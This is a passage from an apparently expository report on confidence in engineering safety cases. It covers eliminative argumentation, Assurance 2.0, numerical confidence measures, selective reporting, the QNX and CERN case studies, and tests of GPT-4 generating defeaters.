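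Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that some defeaters are more likely than others and left the matter for later work. In a later paper that Graydon quotes, they reply that developers would not list low-impact doubts to raise their confidence, just as they would not pad a safety case with negligible hazards. This reply is optimistic, given that Haddon-Cave found military safety cases that gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. It also does not address the part of the objection that applies to honest authors, two of whom can divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, as in the example of paths and blocks.

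Further calculation can make this worse. Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues to convert the counts into a probability distribution, in which 8|10 represents more confidence than 4|5. But 8|10 leaves two doubts open while 4|5 leaves one, so which score is better depends on what the doubts are.

More recent work has mostly moved away from counting. Diemert and colleagues grade confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and ask the author to explain each grade. For a sorting routine, they say code inspection and testing together justify moderate confidence that it has no defects, and a formal proof would justify more. In their air traffic control example, a single missing analysis of which situations the simulations covered keeps a whole branch below high confidence. *Certus* (2025), which presents a language for calculating confidence in assurance cases, treats the credibility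 of a doubt as a matter of degree. Under the stricter rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, one unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported.

The original method does not resolve this objection, and the graded versions resolve it only to the extent that people choose the grades well. An engineer who believes that the aircraft is "safe anyway" will probably choose grades that support that belief. The list of doubts is still useful without a score, because a reader can see that the remaining doubt about the door concerns very low speeds and decide how much it matters.

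### Doubts chosen because they are easy to remove

An author may also list weak doubts just to eliminate them. Suppose the door case's author adds eight doubts that the existing tests already rule out, such as "Unless the controller obeys the button at exactly 60 km/h". The score rises from 6|7 to 14|15, which looks more impressive.

The method has a partial answer, since Goodenough and colleagues tell readers to look at the doubts that remain, and one remains here however much the argument is padded. But an author can remove that doubt from the count by leaving it out. An author who never mentions speeds below 5 km/h scores 6|6 and appears to have no doubts left. Nothing in the notation prevents this, so the author who avoids the hard questions gets the safest-looking result.

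A better record of where the doubts came from would help. Gohar and colleagues derive 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, and several cover information that a finished diagram leaves out. They want authors to record how each doubt was found, because this shows whether the search was systematic or lucky. They also want a record of the reasons for dismissing any potential doubt and of the challenges and replies, including rejected arguments. If the door case's author had dismissed a question about wet leaves, a later reviewer could find the exchange.

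Such a record is only as good as the challenges people made. An author who works alone, and would rather not be challenged, can fill in every field truthfully and still list only easy doubts. A brake engineer would notice what was missing, but a reader who did not know the system might well be reassured. The companies whose safety cases most need the technique may also not want to use it. BlackBerry QNX, which used it for a certification in 2018, observes that looking for hidden problems may not suit a company trying to push through an inadequate product.

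### The size of the diagrams

Eliminative arguments grow quickly. In an ordinary GSN diagram, the claim about the keypad markings takes three boxes: the claim, a design review and a log of user errors. The eliminative version takes fourteen, because it adds eight defeaters, two inference rules and another claim. If a whole safety case grew at the same rate, 300 boxes would become 1,400. Practitioners interviewed by Cheng and colleagues already rated navigating very large cases as their greatest difficulty.

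Goodenough and colleagues said in 2012 that they had yet to test whether the idea scales. Diemert and colleagues have since relaxed one of the original rules, so authors can break a complex claim into sub-claims without phrasing every step as a doubt. Software can also hide branches that a reader doesn't need. These changes make the diagrams easier to handle, but somebody still has to think of the doubts, answer them and check the answers.

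The obvious way to save effort is to use the method only where the risk is greatest. Hawkins and colleagues, whose work on confidence arguments Goodenough and colleagues build on, expect this to be necessary for very large cases. This is sensible, but someone must then judge which parts are risky before anyone has looked for doubts about them. The Nimrod hazard analysis had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable", so a team short of time would probably have left that branch until last.

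## Assurance 2.0: weighing evidence and testing for soundness

In eliminative argumentation, the reader must judge how much the remaining doubts matter. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, set out a stricter procedure, in which the author argues that the system is safe and then attacks that argument. They first judge whether the argument is sound, yes or no, and only if it is do they assess how confident anyone should be in its conclusion, which is a matter of degree. Engineers often fail to separate these two judgements.

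The work has four stages, which overlap in practice. The author makes every step of the argument valid. Assessors decide whether each piece of evidence is weighty enough to establish its claim. Everyone searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

### Steps with stated conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby call the missing premise that makes a step valid a side-claim. In the invented train door case, let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the sub-claims about the button, the motor and the latch, and let C be the claim that the doors stay shut while the train is moving. The side-claim W is that the manufacturer has identified every hazard and considered the hazards in combination as well as singly. The step then has this form:

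(W and S₁ and S₂ and S₃) implies C

Logically, W is a claim like the others, so it needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. In the door case, the only evidence for W was a comparison that two engineers made with an old list.

Authors may use only five kinds of step. They can split a claim into parts, make a vague claim precise, move from a claim about one thing to a claim about another (such as from a design to the finished product), calculate one quantity from others, or attach evidence. This restriction makes the argument easier to check.

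Evidence supports the argument in two steps. The author first claims "something measured", such as that the controller refused 600 button presses on a dry track. The author then claims "something useful", such as that the controller ignores the button whenever the train is moving. Separating the two claims makes it easier to see how far the second goes beyond the data.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Aircraft that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because these figures covered only the aircraft that had returned, they showed that an aircraft could survive heavy damage to its fuselage, even though they seemed to show that the fuselage needed the armour. Abraham Wald therefore recommended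 putting armour where the returning aircraft had no holes.

### No credible new information

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished when it is indefeasible. They mean that its support is strong enough, and its author has dealt with reasonable doubts thoroughly enough, for the assessors to be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and colleagues express the same standard by saying that no credible new information would change the judgement that the argument is sound.

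The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. Many philosophers treated knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. Bertrand Russell had already described a similar case, in which someone reads the correct time from a clock that has stopped. Their belief is true, and looking at a clock is normally a good reason for it, but they do not know the time. In 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed a further condition for knowledge, roughly that no other truth would destroy the person's justification if they learnt it. The person looking at the clock fails this condition because learning that it had stopped would destroy their justification.

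An engineer can be right by luck in the same way. Suppose the train with the flawed doors runs only in a tunnel, where there are no leaves and the wheels never slide. The doors are safe there, but the original safety case does not explain why, and the operator might move the train to another line.

Philosophers can define knowledge by reference to truths that nobody has discovered, but assessors cannot check for those, so Assurance 2.0 has to rely on assessors' confidence that no important ones exist. Before the brake engineer read the door case, its author might honestly have called it indefeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare searching for defeaters to searching for hazards. They would judge the search by the method's track record and its users' diligence, not by how many defeaters it found.

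### How much a passed test is worth

Evidence rarely proves a claim, so assessors must decide when it is strong enough for them to treat the claim as established. The natural measure is P(C|E), the probability that the claim C is true given the evidence E, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it can be high merely because the assessor already believed the claim. They prefer confirmation measures, which are meant to capture how much the evidence itself contributes.

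Several of these measures use the likelihood ratio, P(E|C)/P(E|not C). This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its odds after seeing the evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe system would pass an easy test with probability 0.99, and an unsafe one with probability 0.90. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.1, so a pass raises the assessor's probability that the system is safe from 50 per cent to only 52 per cent. A safe system would also pass a hard test with probability 0.99, but an unsafe one with probability 0.05. The ratio is now about 20, so a pass raises the assessor's probability from 50 per cent to 95 per cent.

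Four of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, named after the people who proposed them, give these results (with logarithms to base 10):

| Measure | Calculation | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Logarithm of the likelihood ratio | 0.04 | 1.30 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | Difference between the two likelihoods, divided by their sum | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Keynes | Logarithm of the claim's probability after the test divided by its probability before | 0.02 | 0.28 |
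| Eells | Claim's probability after the test minus its probability before | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The measures agree here but can disagree in other cases. Evidence that raises a probability from 1 to 5 per cent scores higher on Keynes's measure than evidence that raises one from 50 to 95 per cent, while Good's measure ranks them the other way round. Bloomfield and Rushby think such disagreements rarely matter in assurance, where assessors want evidence strong enough to score well on any of the measures.

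An assessor who was already 95 per cent sure would still be about 95 per cent sure after the easy test. Someone who saw only the final figure could not tell this assessor from one who had started with an open mind and been persuaded by the hard test. People who believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could have remained highly confident after almost any test.

The same mathematics supports Cohen's view that varied evidence is worth more than repeated evidence. If the assessor already has evidence E₁, new evidence E₂ multiplies the probability of the claim by P(E₂|C and E₁)/P(E₂|E₁). After 600 refusals on a dry track, another refusal there is almost certain whether or not the doors are safe, so the multiplier is close to 1. Suppose the assessor now thinks the doors are 55 per cent likely to be safe and 60 per cent likely to pass a test on greased rails. Safe doors would pass that test with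 probability 0.99, so the multiplier is 0.99/0.60 = 1.65, and a pass raises the probability of safety to about 91 per cent.

P(E|not C) is hard to estimate because it depends on all the ways the system could be unsafe. If the only possible fault were a controller that often obeyed the button at speed, unsafe doors would almost certainly fail at least one of the 600 attempts, and the ratio would be very large. If the only possible fault were one that appears when the wheels slide, unsafe doors would pass all 600, and the ratio would be about 1. If both faults are equally likely, the ratio is about 2. An author who has never thought of sliding wheels will sincerely believe the ratio is very large.

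Asking for P(E|not C) is still useful because the author has to imagine an unsafe system that passes the test. This resembles the instruction to "consider the opposite", which reduced bias in Lord and colleagues' laboratory experiments.

Bloomfield and Rushby require the weight of evidence to pass a threshold but do not give one. They advise assessors to experiment with numbers to find a suitable threshold, and they accept informal use of the measures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that they give no threshold because it depends on the system and how dangerous it is. That is reasonable, but it lets a persuasive author argue about the threshold as well. Assessors would be safer choosing it before they see the results.

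### What selective reporting does

These calculations assume that the reader knows how the author obtained the evidence. Suppose a safe system passes a test with probability 0.99 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. If the author runs the test once and reports a pass, the likelihood ratio is 3.3. If the author instead runs it five times and reports only the best result, an unsafe system passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, assuming the attempts are independent. A safe system is almost certain to pass at least once, so the ratio falls to about 1.2.

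| Attempts made | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least once | Likelihood ratio of "it passed" | Probability of safety, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 51% |

The safety case looks the same in every row. It reports one pass, so a reader who assumes there was a single attempt will be 77 per cent confident whichever row is true.

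If the missing results brought the total to one pass and four failures in five attempts, the full record would be overwhelming evidence that the system is unsafe, since a safe system fails only once in a hundred attempts. An author whose system passed all five attempts would gain by reporting them all, because the ratio would be 3.3⁵, or roughly 390.

An author can report selectively without repeating a test, by choosing among five different tests or five ways of scoring one test, and may sincerely regard the unfavourable results as flawed. Discarding a result can also be justified. For example, the rival door manufacturer's later trials on greased rails were fair evidence about its changed design, and the reader could judge this because the safety case described the two early failures.

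Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-claim about the provenance of each piece of evidence, which must establish, for instance, that the team tested the real system and followed a sound procedure correctly. The side-claim should also state how many attempts the team made and what happened in the ones it doesn't cite. An author who wants to hide failures would then have to lie rather than just leave them out.

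### Doubts about doubts

Anyone can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", to any part of an Assurance 2.0 argument. Bloomfield and colleagues treat such a doubt as a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. Until someone resolves it, the claim it affects and every claim above that one count as unsupported, regardless of other evidence.

If the investigation confirms the defeater, the author must correct the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a residual doubt. If the defeater seems to be a false alarm, the author can attack it with a second defeater, which needs its own supporting argument.

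Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The argument is that the light is in order because the bulb, switch and wiring are in order, with a side-claim that nothing else matters. One defeater for the side-claim is that the light might work now but fail soon, because the bulb, switch or wiring could wear out. A second defeater, aimed at the first, is that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. Nobody has addressed wear in the switch and wiring, so the first defeater still stands and the claim that the light is in order is unsupported. The case's author should therefore expand it to cover future failures.

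An unsupported claim may still be true. If a latch on the train door failed its load test, the claim that the latch holds would be false, but the motor might still keep the door shut. Concluding that the door is unsafe merely because one argument for its safety has failed would be a fallacy called denying the antecedent.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes two views of whether resolving a defeater should increase confidence in an argument. Some people think that it only returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. Others, including the developers of eliminative argumentation, think it justifies some extra confidence. The rules of Assurance 2.0 give no extra credit, because they treat a claim whose defeater has failed as if the defeater had never existed. Authors therefore gain nothing in the formal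 assessment by raising and resolving doubts, whether trivial or serious.

### Why the argument stays positive

In classical logic, showing that a system is not unsafe is the same as showing that it is safe, so authors who like eliminative argumentation can use it within Assurance 2.0 by attaching the negation of the top-level claim as a defeater and refuting it. Bloomfield and colleagues still favour a positive argument. They regard defeaters as temporary and think the author should resolve them before submitting the case. Their colleague Shankar calls an assurance argument "a brief, not a debate". Evaluators need to understand why the system is safe, and a record of every dispute could make the reasons harder to find.

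The two methods differ less than this suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete, so an argument based on such a list shows only that its author knows of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. An eliminative argument has the same limitation.

The case for keeping the disputes visible is stronger. Without visible defeaters, a finished safety case can resemble a lawyer's brief, which is one-sided by design, and readers cannot tell whether its author spent a year or an afternoon searching for them. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that evaluators may want to know which doubts the developers considered, while others think evaluators should examine the finished argument independently. The Clarissa/asce software can therefore show or hide the old defeaters. Evaluators could first read the argument without them and then look at the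 record.

### Doubts that remain

Some doubts cannot be resolved. For example, a system might tolerate any two faults, and past experience might suggest that this is enough, but three could still occur. Bloomfield and Rushby would have someone estimate how likely such an event is and how much harm it would do, and record the decision to accept the risk.

Assurance 2.0 sorts these doubts by the risk they pose. A significant doubt poses an unacceptable risk by itself, so the author has to remove it or reduce its risk. A minor doubt is acceptable alone, but many of them together might not be. For instance, software that checks programs for errors may raise alarms that fallible people have to dismiss as false. Ten such judgements might be acceptable where a hundred would not. Doubts are negligible if all those of the same kind together pose too little risk to matter.

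This improves on counting doubts because it accounts for how serious they are and how they add up. But like the graded versions of eliminative argumentation, it depends on people choosing the grades well. A written reason for grading the Nimrod's hazard H73 as "Tolerable" would have given a later reviewer something to challenge, but would not have made the grade correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want the assessor to finish with a signed-off judgement, which they call a "sentencing statement". In it, the assessor would explain why they believe they understand the system, how they explored doubts, and what evidence could have disproved the case. QinetiQ's representative would have found this difficult to write, because they signed off the Nimrod work without reading the reports.

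### The dispute over numerical confidence

Many researchers would like to express confidence in a whole safety case as a number. They typically assign numbers to the evidence and use a formula to combine them into a figure for the top-level claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques. They reproduced the original worked examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. For nine of the twelve, they found a case with implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for this kind of test.

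In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a system has 21 hazards. With good evidence for all of them, the technique gave a sufficiency score of 0.80 to the claim that the developer had dealt with every hazard. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that was almost entirely unfavourable. The score fell only to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad evidence. When they relabelled nineteen of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, the score dropped to 0.08.

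Another technique was barely affected by doubts about whether the list of hazards was complete. Lowering confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90 to 86 per cent.

Graydon and Holloway argue that the people proposing a technique have to show that it works, and that a plausible example is not enough. Only one proposal came with an experiment, on 31 master's students, and another came with a survey of 21 safety experts' opinions. They also worry that people may trust precise-looking numbers more than they should, which would make the numbers a means of persuasion. They do not conclude that the underlying theories of probability are wrong, or that no technique could work.

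Bloomfield and Rushby describe the finding as applying to all twelve techniques, and suspect that the techniques fail because they try to measure soundness and confidence at once. They instead calculate confidence only for cases that people have already judged sound, and suggest two simple formulas. The first multiplies the confidence in each piece of evidence and each assumption, which is appropriate if these are independent. The second adds up the doubt about each (1 minus confidence) and subtracts the total from 1.

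This reply works well against the example with one bad hazard. Strongly unfavourable evidence would make the case unsound, so nobody would calculate a figure. Even if they did, neither formula's result can exceed the confidence in the weakest piece of evidence, so good evidence elsewhere could not hide the problem. The same is true of distrust in the hazard list, as long as the author includes the list's completeness as a side-claim.

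Relabelling hazards remains a problem. If an author is 99 per cent confident about one broad hazard, splitting it into nineteen narrower ones and giving each 99 per cent reduces the product to 83 per cent. An assessor could correct for this by assigning higher confidence to the narrower hazards, but the result would then depend on the assessor's skill as much as on the formula. Bloomfield and Rushby said they intended to try Graydon and Holloway's examples once their tools were fully developed, so their reply was an expectation they had not yet tested.

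Because doubts accumulate, Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas give very low figures for large arguments. With 99 per cent confidence in each of 256 pieces of evidence, the product is less than 8 per cent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found that a fragment with only seven parts needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to reach 95 per cent overall. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the absolute figures mean little, and use them mainly to compare versions of an argument and find its weak parts.

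A reliable figure would be valuable. Let p be the probability that an aircraft type has no dangerous fault, and let q be the probability that a faulty one has a critical failure on each flight. The probability of n flights without such a failure is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ, which never falls below p. If a safety case could justify a p of 0.9, it would justify at least 90 per cent confidence that the type will never have a critical failure of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that their formulas can produce a figure that high for a real case, and expect people to make the final judgement by considering the whole case.

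In the interviews by Diemert and colleagues, 13 of the 19 practitioners had a negative view of methods that score confidence numerically, and only one had a positive view. Practitioners also named the extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), Diemert and Weber later modelled how that work grows with the size of the argument, and estimated that Certus takes less effort on average than two older methods. Researchers continue to propose new techniques, such as the one in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026).

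Reducing the effort that numerical methods require would not make their results more accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar figures for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Agreement between assessors would be the easiest to test, but it would not be enough, since a method that always reported "medium confidence" would produce perfect agreement.

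## What engineers and language models find when asked for doubts

BlackBerry QNX prepared safety cases for its operating system in 2010 and in every year from 2012 to 2016, and each one satisfied the certification auditors. For the 2018 certification of the same product, the company's engineers used eliminative argumentation. Hobbs reports that they found more than twenty problems that all the earlier cases had missed.

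The company had prepared the earlier cases with care, making two versions of each argument. It drew one in GSN because external auditors expected that format. To convince its own safety engineers, it built the other as a Bayesian belief network, which connects claims by probabilities. The network could express doubt and give some evidence more weight, but it did not reveal these problems either. In 2018 the engineers added doubts to the GSN diagram and dropped the network, which saved a significant amount of work.

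Some of the problems were technical and others lay in how the company worked. The engineers fixed the trivial ones immediately. For those that would take longer, the company sent thirteen "concession requests" to its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it does not fully follow a particular paragraph of the standard and cannot fix this at once, and sets out a plan for doing so.

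### Asking for the exception

One of the problems concerned static analysis, in which a tool checks code for errors without running it. Programmers at QNX had to publish the tool's results whenever they submitted a code change for review, and to justify any new warning. The company had always asked whether programmers followed this rule when it prepared the earlier cases. The programmers said they did, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer.

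In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when the rule was not followed. Some programmers said that they always published the results for the first version of a change, but did not always publish new results after making corrections for reviewers. This had bothered them for a while.

Hobbs accepts that this might not be important in itself. He believes the programmers would have reported a serious safety problem, but this one was too small to report and nobody had given them a chance to mention it. When people are asked "Is the process followed?", they are likely to describe what usually happens, so the programmers could honestly answer yes, whereas being asked for an exception requires them to remember only one. The same approach revealed that the company sometimes missed its schedule for sending customers a document about bugs that might affect safety.

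Another example came from fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause errors in the operating system's core to see how it copes. The engineers wrote down several doubts, including that the tests were too infrequent, missed crucial data structures, and caused errors unlike the random ones that occur in the field. They could not fully remove the last doubt, so the company began making the tests more realistic. The testers could have run every test correctly and still learnt little about real errors, just as the team testing the train door learnt nothing about wet leaves.

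### What the QNX report cannot show

The QNX report compares one team's work before and after a change, without a control group. Engineers who look at a familiar product in any new way may find new problems. Hobbs says that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes, although they had not. He does not say how long the 2018 search took or how many doubts the engineers raised, only that they raised many and eliminated most.

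The company was reporting on itself, and Hobbs already suspected that GSN encouraged confirmation bias. Still, a company would not invent thirteen admissions of non-compliance to impress its certifier, so the problems were very probably real. It is less clear that eliminative argumentation exposed them. The engineers changed both the notation and the questions they asked their colleagues, and the question seems to have revealed the static-analysis problem. A company could ask that question while drawing an ordinary GSN diagram, or without writing a safety case at all.

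### Doubts about the Large Hadron Collider

A more detailed report concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator at CERN, the European nuclear research organisation. Its beams carry enough energy to damage the machine, so a protection system monitors them and, if they become unstable, diverts them into a large graphite block within 400 millionths of a second. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, describes an eliminative argument for this system. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, later examined the argument's cost and findings.

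Four engineers took about 92 working days, spread over three months, to build an argument from twelve public documents. The argument has 506 elements, of which 105 are doubts. The engineers sorted the doubts by how well the documents dealt with them, and three senior CERN experts then corrected the sorting.

| How the doubt stood | Engineers' count | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| Risk not mitigated | 9 | 7 |
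| Scenario not explored in the documents | 6 | 3 |
| Risk addressed, but not in detail | 24 | 14 |
| Understood | 50 | 57 |
| Well understood | 13 | 23 |
| Not a relevant risk | 3 | 1 |

CERN already knew about most of these doubts, as expected for a mature machine. Millet and colleagues say that all ten doubts in the first two rows expose unmitigated risks. Viger and colleagues say only that the public documents did not detail them, which seems safer. For three of the ten, the experts confirmed that the doubt was relevant and that the public documents contained no mitigation, but CERN might have had an unpublished one.

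Viger and colleagues also calculate that the engineers' doubts had a precision of 1 (every doubt they classed as relevant was relevant) and a recall of 0.94 (they found 102 of the 108 relevant doubts). These figures are less impressive than they look, because a doubt counted as relevant even if CERN had dealt with it thoroughly years before. The total of 108 also includes only doubts that the engineers wrote down or that the experts added while reading the engineers' argument, so a danger that nobody thought of would not lower the recall. The three experts are also co-authors of the later paper.

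The way the doubts connected parts of the argument is better evidence for the method. Each engineer wrote the branch for one of four subsystems, and the team met regularly to compare branches. They found six places where one branch depended on another, and all six lay beneath a doubt. For example, the equipment that absorbs stray particles can cope with a beam of normal density, but another subsystem has to ensure that density. The engineer responsible for the absorbers had recorded the doubt that the beam might be abnormal, and the team answered it using a colleague's branch. The European airspace study that Greenwell and colleagues examined had left a gap of this kind.

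Viger and colleagues rightly call the cost negligible compared with the roughly $200 million that CERN spent on the protection system. However, they did not test what another kind of review could have found in 92 days, which a manager would want to know. Several of the researchers work for Critical Systems Labs, which specialises in assurance cases and makes the software they used.

Other reports from industry contain less detail. According to Viger and colleagues, two engineers from the same company described in 2020 how they had used the method on four automotive systems, two rail systems and one industrial control system, with arguments of 14 to 513 elements. The engineers thought it increased confidence and helped independent assessors, but they presented these lessons informally and did not publish the full cases.

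Diemert and colleagues give an example based on a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for an air traffic management system. Two aircraft in the same airspace sometimes have the same identifying code, and the software could then display one aircraft's altitude as the other's. In their argument, they raise doubts about whether the system detects duplicate codes quickly enough. They use the example to illustrate a way of arranging evidence, and do not report how much effort the argument took or whether any of the doubts exposed a problem.

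### Keeping a record of each doubt

The QNX programmers' worry about static analysis was useful because it was specific. In a diagram it might have become "Unless the process is not followed", which would help nobody. The defeater cards that Gohar and colleagues propose are meant to prevent this. Each card has an identifier, version, date and status, followed by six groups of questions:

| Heading | What the author records |
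|---|---|
| What | The claim or evidence in doubt, the doubt itself, and how someone discovered it |
| Why | The reasons for the doubt, the assumptions behind it, and how serious it is |
| Who | The expertise of the people, or the tools, that raised and reviewed it |
| When | What triggers the problem, how often, and at what stage of the system's life |
| Where | The component affected and the conditions of use |
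| How | The mitigation, its limits, how to monitor the problem, and the remaining risk |

One of their sample cards concerns a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals to detect nearby aircraft. The safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. According to the card, if a sensor is badly calibrated, combining the readings can make errors worse, and the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed mitigation is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun.

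The card makes it fairly easy to see that this mitigation is incomplete. Keeping the camera away from the sun should help with glare, but it does nothing about radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause, or about bad calibration. A ticked box reading "Unless the sensors disagree" would have hidden this.

If an author lists trivial doubts to inflate confidence, the "why" questions help expose those doubts, because the author has to state how serious each one is. For serious doubts that the author leaves out, which the questions don't address, Gohar and colleagues suggest rules for when a list is complete, automatic searches of logs and failure records, and third-party assessment. Searching failure records seems the most promising for the train door, since that is how the rival manufacturer found the sliding problem.

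Gohar and colleagues give two worked examples and have published twelve more cards from seven systems. They report that reviewers could understand the cards. The cards show that the people who designed the form can fill it in, but without a user study, nobody knows whether reviewers with cards find more faults than reviewers without them.

### Doubts from a language model

Thinking of doubts takes time and expertise, so researchers have asked large language models to do it. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, argues that this is safer than having a model write the safety case. A fact the model invents when raising a doubt wastes some of the engineers' time, but one it invents when arguing that a system is safe may make them falsely confident. This is right about any single doubt, but a long list of weak ones could also tire the reviewers or convince a busy official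 that someone has searched thoroughly.

The published tests mostly used versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Models in late 2026 are far more capable, so the hit rates below are out of date, but they still show how hard it is to judge a model's doubts.

The first of these tests, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024), gave GPT-4 Turbo nine fragments of safety arguments, eight of them from the CERN case. Two assessors rated how reasonable the model's doubts were, on a scale where lower was better.

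| Instructions to the model | No background on the system | With background |
|---|---|---|
| No example of a doubt | 4.72 (mostly unreasonable) | 4.00 (slightly reasonable) |
| One example | 2.94 (moderately reasonable) | 3.89 (slightly reasonable) |

A single example helped a great deal. Background information helped only when there was no example, perhaps because it was poorly organised. Khakzad Shahandashti also measured how closely the model's doubts resembled those that engineers had written for the same fragments. Similarity is an odd target for a tool whose main attraction is that it might find doubts the engineers missed. The fragments were public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

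In the project that Viger describes, eight practitioners used GPT-4 to raise doubts while developing safety cases, and they added about 32 per cent of those doubts to their arguments. They found the model especially useful for checking their work after a first pass of their own. Reviewers also assessed 171 of the model's doubts. About 52 per cent stated concretely what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered, while about 5 per cent were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

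These figures leave a wide range for the share of useless doubts, since a doubt that the practitioners did not add might have been vague, repeated or already covered. QNX's engineers could answer many of the doubts that people raised there, which is how the method is supposed to work. A doubt is useless if investigating it could not have revealed anything, and such doubts are harder to count.

### Whether experts can tell good doubts from bad

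Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to the GPT-4 doubts and checked how far two expert reviewers had agreed about them. The reviewers had given each part of a doubt 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

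A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest was for GPT-4's reasons for 75 doubts about a car's adaptive cruise control. The two reviewers gave the same mark to 42 of the reasons, or 56 per cent, but both gave mostly 2s, so they would have agreed on about 57 per cent by chance.

One reviewer marked 20 of the 75 reasons below 2, and the other marked 25. Their totals imply that they both marked only six or seven of the same reasons below 2, about as many as if each had chosen at random. So the reviewers found similar numbers of weak reasons but hardly agreed on which ones were weak. If a company had one of them filter the model's output, its choice of reviewer would largely determine which doubts it kept.

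The marks also measure how specific and plausible a doubt is, not whether it is true of the system. One of GPT-4's doubts about CERN was that the protection system relies entirely on its beam loss monitors. The sample analysis gives the description of this flaw full marks. But Viger and colleagues explain that other equipment can also trigger a beam dump, often before the monitors detect anything. The doubt deserves a brief reply, though an engineer who knew the machine probably would not have raised it.

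Rohlinger and colleagues propose replacing some of this human judgement with a classifier, a program trained on doubts about which the reviewers had mostly agreed. They report an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.84. This score seems to count a mark as correct if it matches either reviewer, a test that is very easy to pass when the reviewers disagree. Their published figures imply that, for the cruise-control reasons in the test set, a program that gave every doubt a 2 would have matched at least one reviewer in 40 of 42 cases. The main version of the classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately. The classifier may be more consistent than people, but there is little sign that it is better at recognising a good doubt.

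Graydon made a more basic criticism in 2025. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, he pointed out that this research often uses "defeater" to mean a hazard or a way the system could fail, rather than a flaw in the argument. Engineers already have methods for finding hazards, and asking a model for generic doubts may not replace them.

### Shared blind spots

In the study with practitioners, people alone found about 23 per cent of the doubts and the model alone found about 30 per cent. This suggests that GPT-4 did not simply share the engineers' blind spots, but the figures do not show how many doubts both missed. Estimating that number from the overlap, as one can with Greenwell's two readers, would mean assuming that the engineers and the model miss doubts independently. They may not, because both have learnt from much the same textbooks, standards and accident reports.

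The doubts a model can find also depend on what it can read. Railway engineers have written a great deal about wheels sliding on wet leaves, so a model might well raise that doubt about the train door even if the author had never heard of it. But no document at QNX recorded that programmers sometimes skipped the second static analysis. The programmers knew, and they mentioned it when a colleague asked. A model that read only the safety case could have suggested the question, but somebody would still have had to ask them.

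The author's selection of documents can therefore make the model miss the same evidence the author did. Suppose the engineer who blamed faulty lamps for the train driver's report files it with the electrical complaints. If the model receives only the safety case and its test results, its input will not include the report. Giving it the complaints file would probably help more than asking it for more doubts.

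## What makes a reviewer's challenge independent

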